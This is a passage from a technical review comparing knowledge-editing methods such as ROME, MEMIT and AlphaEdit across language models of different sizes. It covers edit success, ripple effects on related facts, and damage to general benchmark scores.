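The first row is at its ceiling in every model. An edit counts as successful there if the new answer is more likely than the old one, even if the model would write something else. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the new answer had to be the model's top prediction, and efficacy was still 96.6%, 99.6% and 99.8% in the three GPT-2 models. Even this stricter score therefore left almost no room for improvement above 774M.

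The score for neighbouring subjects rises with model size both before and after the edit. The edit lowers the score by about 2 to 4 points in every model, with the largest drop in GPT-J. These results show no sign that longer keys reduce the damage to neighbouring facts.

The third row is better evidence for an effect of size. When the prompt was rephrased, the new answer's average lead over the old one grew from 57 to 74 points, the opposite of what we would expect from redundancy. But the lead grew by only 6 points within the GPT-2 family, and the larger jump came with the change to GPT-J.

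Model size made little difference to the main score for free text, which measured how closely the text resembled Wikipedia articles about subjects that really had the new property. Meng and colleagues reported scores of 41.9 for both GPT-2 774M and GPT-2 1.5B, and 43.0 for GPT-J.

GPT-J did seem better than GPT-2 1.5B at preserving what kind of thing an edited subject was. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 1.5B described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, while GPT-J wrote about a planned update for the game. Meng and colleagues suggested that GPT-J's larger memory might explain the difference, but they compared only a few examples.

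### Whether related facts change too

An edit can succeed and still leave a model's answers inconsistent. If an edit changes a person's country from France to Japan, the model should also name Tokyo as the capital of that person's country but still give the same date of birth. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether edits have these effects.

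It has six kinds of test. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
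| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The edited model writes up to 20 tokens, and an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The scores therefore measure how far a successful edit spreads.

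ROME and two other editing methods had an average accuracy of between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Subject aliasing raised these averages, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. With ROME in GPT-2 1.5B, accuracy was only 26.5% for logical generalisation and about 38% for each kind of compositionality.

### Why larger models may have scored higher

Cohen and colleagues also applied ROME to six models from 345M to 20B parameters and found that its average accuracy rose substantially with size. The six were three GPT-2 models, GPT-J 6B, Meta's original LLaMA 7B and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX 20B. Only the GPT-2 models belong to the same family.

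Two of the detailed results show how uneven the rise was. One is the average over all six tests for edits to randomly chosen facts, and the other is for edits to recent facts, tested only on the first kind of compositionality.

| Model | Random facts, all tests | Recent facts, compositionality I |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | not compared here | 35.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 48.8% | 29.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 48.7% | 47.8% |
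| GPT-NeoX 20B | 58.3% | 54.3% |

On compositionality, LLaMA 7B beat GPT-J 6B by 18 points, although the two are almost the same size. GPT-NeoX, which has 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2, beat it by 19 points. Differences between model families could therefore account for the 19-point gain.

The models were also tested on different questions, because Cohen and colleagues dropped any that a model could not answer before the edit. Across the three sets of facts, this left 29% to 71% of the questions for GPT-2 1.5B and 45% to 86% for GPT-NeoX. The extra questions for GPT-NeoX were probably about more obscure facts, which could have raised or lowered its score. Obscurity can make a large difference, since with ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

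A larger model may also be better at combining any two facts, whether it learned them in training or through an edit. The filter on prior knowledge probably removes only part of this advantage. Higher scores would then reflect better reasoning rather than easier editing.

The wrong answers are better evidence of whether larger models hold more backup copies of a fact. If larger models did, the original answer should return more often after failed edits in GPT-NeoX 20B than in smaller models. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models. The original answer returned in 27% of failures in GPT-2 1.5B, 20.5% in LLaMA 7B and 24% in GPT-NeoX 20B. In most failures, all three models either declined to commit to an answer, for example with "unknown", or produced wrong and unrelated text.

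Another weakness of the average over six tests is that a model can score points without changing. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) ran RippleEdits without the filter on prior knowledge and scored written answers. The unedited models scored 56% (GPT-2 1.5B) and 54% (GPT-J), higher than with any of the four editing methods, probably because many of the questions cover facts that should stay the same. A trend with size would be easier to interpret if it covered only the answers that should change.

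### Editing through the prompt

The simplest way to change an answer is to put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this by putting a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the test question. The weights stay the same, so the change lasts only while the sentence is in the prompt.

This method updated related answers to fit a new fact much better than ROME did. Averaged over the three sets of facts, it scored more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX 20B and 29 points higher in LLaMA 7B. These models could therefore work out many consequences of the new fact that they missed after a weight edit.

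Model size had no consistent effect on the accuracy of prompt-based editing. For random facts, accuracy was 82.5% in LLaMA 7B, 81.0% in GPT-NeoX 20B and 90.3% in GPT-3 175B. For recent facts and facts about popular subjects, LLaMA 7B matched or beat GPT-3.

Part of the reason is that GPT-3 declined to answer more often. In a sample of 100 logical generalisation questions per model, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%. On compositionality I questions with recent facts, GPT-3 answered 100% correctly and LLaMA 74.8%. GPT-3, the larger model, may have been better at inferring consequences but trained to be more cautious about unfamiliar claims.

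Prompt-based editing may work only in models above a certain size. Cohen and colleagues left out GPT-2 and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits in each set were testable. But Pohl and colleagues got usable results from both models by stating new facts at the start of the prompt. With 16 facts stated at once, the score for written answers on CounterFact was 40% in GPT-2 1.5B and 51% in GPT-J. On MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the scores were 21% and 20%. GPT-J, the larger model, was better than GPT-2 at using a stated fact but no better at reasoning from it.

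### Where a fact is located and where it can be edited

ROME's developers used causal tracing, which finds the layers that carry a fact, to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, then restored parts of the original computation to see which brought it back. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" for the Space Needle from 92% to 0.1%. If restoring the MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers raises it to 46%, those layers recover about half of the lost probability.

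In GPT-J, facts were generally no easier to edit at the layers where tracing located them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that the model knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. The correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

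They also tried to predict each edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. The contrast between the two predictors is exaggerated because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

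Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The results were similar with rephrased prompts and in GPT-2 1.5B.

They suggested as an explanation that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over several layers, but an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. This weakens the suggestion that larger Gemma 3 models resisted the "owl" vector simply because they recall facts over more layers.

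It does not rule out redundancy, however, because ROME searches for a value strong enough to outweigh the other layers. Similarly, adding a refusal direction can work where removing one does not. Erasing a fact without supplying a new answer would be a better test, but Hase and colleagues used erasure to compare layers, not model sizes.

They also warned that their results might not hold for models larger than GPT-J. Meng and colleagues had traced facts in GPT-NeoX 20B and found a pattern broadly similar to that in smaller models, with MLPs playing a large role at the last token of the subject's name. The tracing shows that the 20B model processes facts in a similar place, but it does not show that one edit can override them as easily.

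### Tests on newer models and in written answers

Most later studies edit small models. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit* (2025) tested ROME and three related methods on four models from 1.5B to 8B. *CounterMoral* (2026) edited moral judgments mainly in GPT-2 1.5B, with a smaller test of ROME in Llama 2 7B. One obstacle is the need for settings for each model. Pohl and colleagues chose GPT-2 1.5B and GPT-J partly because these were the only two models with settings published by the developers of MEMIT, a version of ROME that edits many facts across several layers.

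Their results show that direct success is far from its ceiling when a model has to write the answer. They used MEMIT to make 16 edits at a time and scored the same CounterFact prompts in two ways:

| Model | Right answer ranked above the alternative | Right answer in the written text | Written text, unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 78% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-J 6B | 87% | 46% | 20% |

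The larger model scored 15 points higher on written answers, but it was already 6 or 7 points ahead before any edit. The scores also include neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not change, so they don't measure efficacy alone. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the text, so it can pass by accident. One prompt asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the answer passed because it gave Rome as his birthplace.

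Long answers are even harder to edit. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *AnyEdit* that methods like ROME work poorly when the new answer is longer than about 100 tokens, such as a piece of code or a mathematical derivation. These methods change the activation at a single token, whose influence fades as the answer goes on. Splitting the answer into chunks and editing one token for each chunk worked much better. But they tested only Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so it is unknown whether a single change would influence more of the answer in a larger model.

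*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent comparison by model size. The researchers applied AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME, to 13 models from 1B to 123B parameters, including Llama 3 at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. They used between 1 and 10,000 training examples and tested the new knowledge with four-choice questions. Smaller models changed after fewer examples, but larger models kept their other knowledge more consistent.

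This would support the view that larger models resist editing, but the accuracy scores are too low to rely on. The four Llama models score between roughly 20% and 35%, and guessing would give 25%. In a separate comparison of methods, Luo and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B's rise to 25% accuracy after ten examples as a strength of editing, but a model that had lost the old answer without learning the new one would also score 25%.

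Accuracy reached 50% to 60% on economics questions, so some edits worked. But the experiment doesn't separate the difficulty of changing one fact from the effect of making many edits, which can damage a model's other abilities. The questions were also multiple choice, with four options, so they don't test whether the model can write the answer itself. It is still unknown whether a single fact is harder to edit in a 70B model than in an 8B model.

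## Damage to other abilities when Pythia models of different sizes are edited

An edit can change the intended fact but make a model worse at other tasks, especially when researchers make many edits. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Qi Li and colleagues (2024) edited six sizes of Pythia and concluded that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but their scores don't support so broad a conclusion. With ROME, two mid-sized models declined least, and with MEMIT, no size clearly declined. The unedited models also did little better than guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

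### Ten ROME edits and a hundred MEMIT edits

The Pythia models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Li and colleagues gave them false facts from CounterFact, apparently one at a time, and kept each change before making the next, which researchers call sequential editing. After 10, 50 and 100 edits, they tested the models on four benchmarks. Two are multiple-choice: MMLU, with four options per question, and CommonsenseQA, with five. The table shows accuracy on these two, in per cent:

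| Model | MMLU: unedited | 10 ROME edits | 100 MEMIT edits | CommonsenseQA: unedited | 10 ROME edits | 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4 | 0 | 24.7 | 18.8 | 0 | 19.9 |
| 410M | 26.1 | 0 | 26.3 | 20.6 | 0 | 20.5 |
| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 0 | 21.8 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 | 25.9 | 23.8 | 0 | 24.7 |

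The other two benchmarks are GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The 160M model scored 1.7% and 7.4% on them, respectively, before editing, 0% on both after 10 ROME edits, and 2.4% and 7.4% after 100 MEMIT edits. The 12B model scored 4.9% and 28.7% before editing, 3.8% and 0% after 10 ROME edits, and 5.2% and 29.3% after 100 MEMIT edits.

Li and colleagues report that larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but that size made no difference under MEMIT. Their summary, that larger models have fewer side effects, leaves out the MEMIT result. The claim is doubtful even for ROME. After 10 edits, the two smallest models collapsed completely, but the two largest nearly did too, while the 1B and 2.8B models kept most of their multiple-choice scores. After 50 edits, almost every score was zero at every size.

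Size also cannot explain why Pythia 6.9B broke so early. Llama 2 7B, which is about as large, scored 45.9% on MMLU before editing and 45.7% after 10 ROME edits. Its score fell to 27.0% after 50 edits and to almost zero after 100.

### Scores with almost no room to fall

A score of zero on MMLU or CommonsenseQA means that the model no longer writes a usable answer, since a model that had merely forgotten the answers could still get 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA by guessing. Li and colleagues describe heavily edited models that produced only empty or random text.

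However, a score near chance is a poor measure of what a model knows. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected MMLU score is k + (1 − k)/4. For Pythia 12B's 26.2%, k is about 1.6%. The model could lose everything it knows about the exam's subjects, and its expected score would drop by only 1.2 points. The stable scores under MEMIT therefore show that the models could still answer in the right format, but not that they kept their knowledge.

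The MEMIT test on the Pythia series may also have stopped too early to show damage. It ended at 100 edits, and Llama 2 7B still scored 44.3% on MMLU after 100 MEMIT edits but zero after 500. The published MEMIT scores for Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B are identical to four decimal places on every benchmark, so one set is probably a copying error. Li and colleagues also do not report how many edits succeeded at each size, so a method could look harmless because it failed to change a model's answers.

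*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that would avoid the problem of low scores. It counts how often the edited model gives the same answer to an unrelated question as it did before the edit, whether or not that answer was right. Even a model that knows very little can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 100%. The paper applies the measure to three models from different families, and nobody has yet used it to compare Pythia models of different sizes.

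### How MEMIT spreads an update

ROME changes one matrix so that it returns exactly the new value for one subject. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, instead solves for many facts together and divides the change among several layers.

For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the model give the new answer. It then updates a range of layers in order, from layer 3 to layer 8 in GPT-J. The first layer is updated to produce a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer produces the rest. Each layer would contribute one sixth of the total if every update produced its full share. Since each update alters the input to later layers, MEMIT recalculates the activations before updating the next one.

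Within a layer, it chooses the update Δ that minimises the total squared error over old and new facts:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited subjects, and the columns of R are the differences between each key's target value and its current value. C describes the stored keys, as in ROME, but MEMIT multiplies it by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. Because MEMIT solves for all the new keys at once, the solution accounts for overlaps between them. Editing one fact at a time, as in the Pythia experiment, loses this advantage.

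In the earlier landmark example, the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), and the edit should move its value from (1, 0) for Paris to (0, 1) for Rome. If C is the identity matrix, ROME moves the value all the way, but MEMIT's formula moves it only to (0.5, 0.5). If C is twice the identity, MEMIT's formula moves it only a third of the way. Later layers then have to make up the difference.

This compromise makes mass editing possible. In GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and got worse from 32 onwards. After 10,000 edits, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one no more than half the time, while MEMIT did so 98.9% of the time.

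Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer, the paper that introduced MEMIT, also reports 10,000 edits in GPT-NeoX 20B, where the damage was no smaller than in GPT-J 6B. The share of neighbouring facts for which the old answer remained more likely than the new one fell by 9.8 points in GPT-J and 10.8 in GPT-NeoX. A measure of variety in the generated text fell by 2.5 in GPT-J, from 622.4, and by 14.0 in GPT-NeoX, from 620.4. The models come from different families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does not support the claim that larger models are damaged less by editing.

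### Whether a wider matrix dilutes an edit

If larger models do tolerate ROME better, one possible reason is that the same update is a smaller share of a larger matrix. The following illustration uses invented numbers, with a typical matrix entry of 0.02. The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| | Narrow matrix | Wide matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1,000 × 4,000 | 5,000 × 20,000 |
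| Norm of the matrix | 40 | 200 |
| One update with a norm of 10 | 25% | 5% |
| The same update split over five layers, with a norm of 2 in each | 5% | 1% |

If damage began at about 10%, the concentrated update would harm only the narrow model, and the split update would harm neither. This would produce the pattern that Li and colleagues describe, in which model size affects the damage under ROME but not under MEMIT.

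The illustration holds only if the entries and the update stay the same size as models get wider, which is unlikely. Weights are often smaller in wider matrices. If they shrink with the square root of the width, the wide matrix has a norm of 89. The update may also grow, because a longer residual stream needs a larger change. MEMIT allows for this by capping the change at a fraction of the stream's original length, which *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives as 0.75 for GPT-J and 0.9 for LLaMA. If the update's norm also grows with the square root of the width, it becomes 22, which is 25% of 89, and the wide model has no advantage.

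An update that is small relative to the whole matrix can still do a lot of harm, because a ROME update acts in a single direction. If the wide matrix in the table stretched inputs equally in 5,000 directions, it would stretch each by about 2.8, while the update alone would stretch its one direction by 10. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that a method designed to keep the edited matrix numerically stable preserved Llama 3 8B's general abilities better than earlier methods. How an update changes the matrix may therefore matter more than the update's relative size.

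*REPAIR* (2025) suggests a different reason, which is that small models concentrate knowledge in fewer parameters and larger ones spread it out. This is close to the redundancy prediction. In its tests, a 1.5B DeepSeek model kept up with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after a few edits but collapsed after many. These models differ in more than size, so the results cannot show that spread-out knowledge was the cause. Neither explanation fits the Pythia scores well, since both predict that the 6.9B and 12B models would outlast the 1B model.

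### AlphaEdit in models from 1B to 8B

AlphaEdit tries to prevent side effects by removing the part of each update that would act on stored keys. Suppose the only stored key is (0, 1) and an update would respond to the direction (0.6, 0.8). AlphaEdit keeps only (0.6, 0), which leaves the stored key's value unchanged. In a real model, the stored keys point in almost every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit protects the main directions and edits along the rest.

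Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits in models that include three sizes of Llama:

| Measure | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt: new answer more likely | 91.7% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Neighbours before editing: old answer more likely | 85.1% | 87.1% | 89.5% |
| Neighbours after editing | 60.0% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
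| Loss for neighbours | 25.2 points | 20.7 points | 20.5 points |

The 1B model lost the most, even though fewer of its edits succeeded. The 3B and 8B models lost the same amount. These results are clearer evidence than the Pythia scores that larger models tolerate editing better, because all three models started well above chance. However, the advantage is small and doesn't grow from 3B to 8B. The 8B model also comes from an earlier release than the other two.

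The larger model also collapsed after more edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3 8B started with a score above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1 at 10,000. The 3B model collapsed within the first few thousand. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, GPT-2 1.5B and GPT-J stayed almost level, but only because they started so low. Llama 3 8B ended at about the same score, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean that a model is more robust.

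*HoReN* (2026) found a similar limit in Llama 3.1 8B, where the score on unrelated questions fell from 0.65 after 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to 0.03 after 5,000. *HoReN* attributes the drop to the method's fixed list of protected directions, which leaves out the directions that later edits use. A wider model might have more unprotected directions to fill before its score drops, but nobody has tested that across model sizes.

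Differences between model families and settings can easily hide an effect of size. AlphaEdit failed to install most facts in Gemma 2 2B, possibly because that model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) made up to 100 medical edits and found a much larger decline in Qwen 7B than in Llama 3B or 8B. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's mathematics and coding scores almost to zero when Wikipedia text determined which keys to protect, but barely lowered them when other text did.

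### Qwen2.5 from 7B to 72B

The widest recent comparison within a model family uses ordinary fine-tuning of a single weight matrix. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier researchers got poor results from fine-tuning because they trained on each fact until the model had learned it and then moved on, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches. They measured damage as the change in the average score on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

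After 1,000 edits to a layer a quarter of the way through each model, Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B each gave at least 99% of the new answers correctly. The average benchmark score before editing was 58.5 at 7B and 64.8 at 72B, and editing changed it by less than 1.5 points at every size. These results show no clear effect of size. They are better evidence than the Pythia results because all four models started with substantial abilities and learned nearly all the facts. Even after 100,000 edits, the 72B model's average fell by only 2.3 points.

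Edits carried over less well to rephrased questions in larger models, with accuracy falling from 83% at 7B to 78% at 14B and 68% at both 32B and 72B. This fits the redundancy prediction and is the opposite of the trend with ROME from GPT-2 to GPT-J. But of these four models, Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the 7B one, and accuracy on rephrased questions varied considerably between layers in the models they searched. The larger models may have scored lower only because they were edited at a worse layer.

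The same study shows why damage is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits succeeded. Two other methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, left the benchmark average almost unchanged or slightly higher in both the 7B and 14B models. But RLEdit installed only 37% of the facts at 7B and 31% at 14B, and UltraEdit installed only 44% and 34%.

The choice of method mattered far more than size. After 3,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the average score was 59.1 with localised fine-tuning, 47.9 with MEMIT and 16.3 with AlphaEdit. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, at 54.7 against 25.7. Suresh and Hariharan had also found that AlphaEdit worked well in Qwen2.5 3B. Because the two studies used different settings and tests, that result and the collapse at 7B are not reliable evidence that larger Qwen models are much more fragile.

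Editing can also cause damage that doesn't show up in average scores. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (2026) found that repeated edits made models worse at telling good evidence from bad while their accuracy held steady. Yang and colleagues did not test this, so larger models could still differ from smaller ones in ways that the five benchmarks do not measure.

### Editing damage and steering damage

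The evidence on steering damage was also mixed. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B stayed coherent at higher steering strengths than the 8B model but lost more on MMLU. The 70B model could look fragile under steering because its high starting score had more room to fall. Pythia models of every size scored near chance, so they could look robust under MEMIT even if editing damaged them.

Editing and steering also differ in how much they affect at once. An edit acts mainly on one subject, but its side effects add up with those of later edits, whereas a steering vector affects every token while it is in use. A model could therefore tolerate thousands of edits and still break down under one strong steering vector. A fair comparison would need to apply both methods to the same model family, raise the steering strength and the number of edits until both methods succeeded equally often, and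 then measure what share of the original model's correct answers each method preserved.
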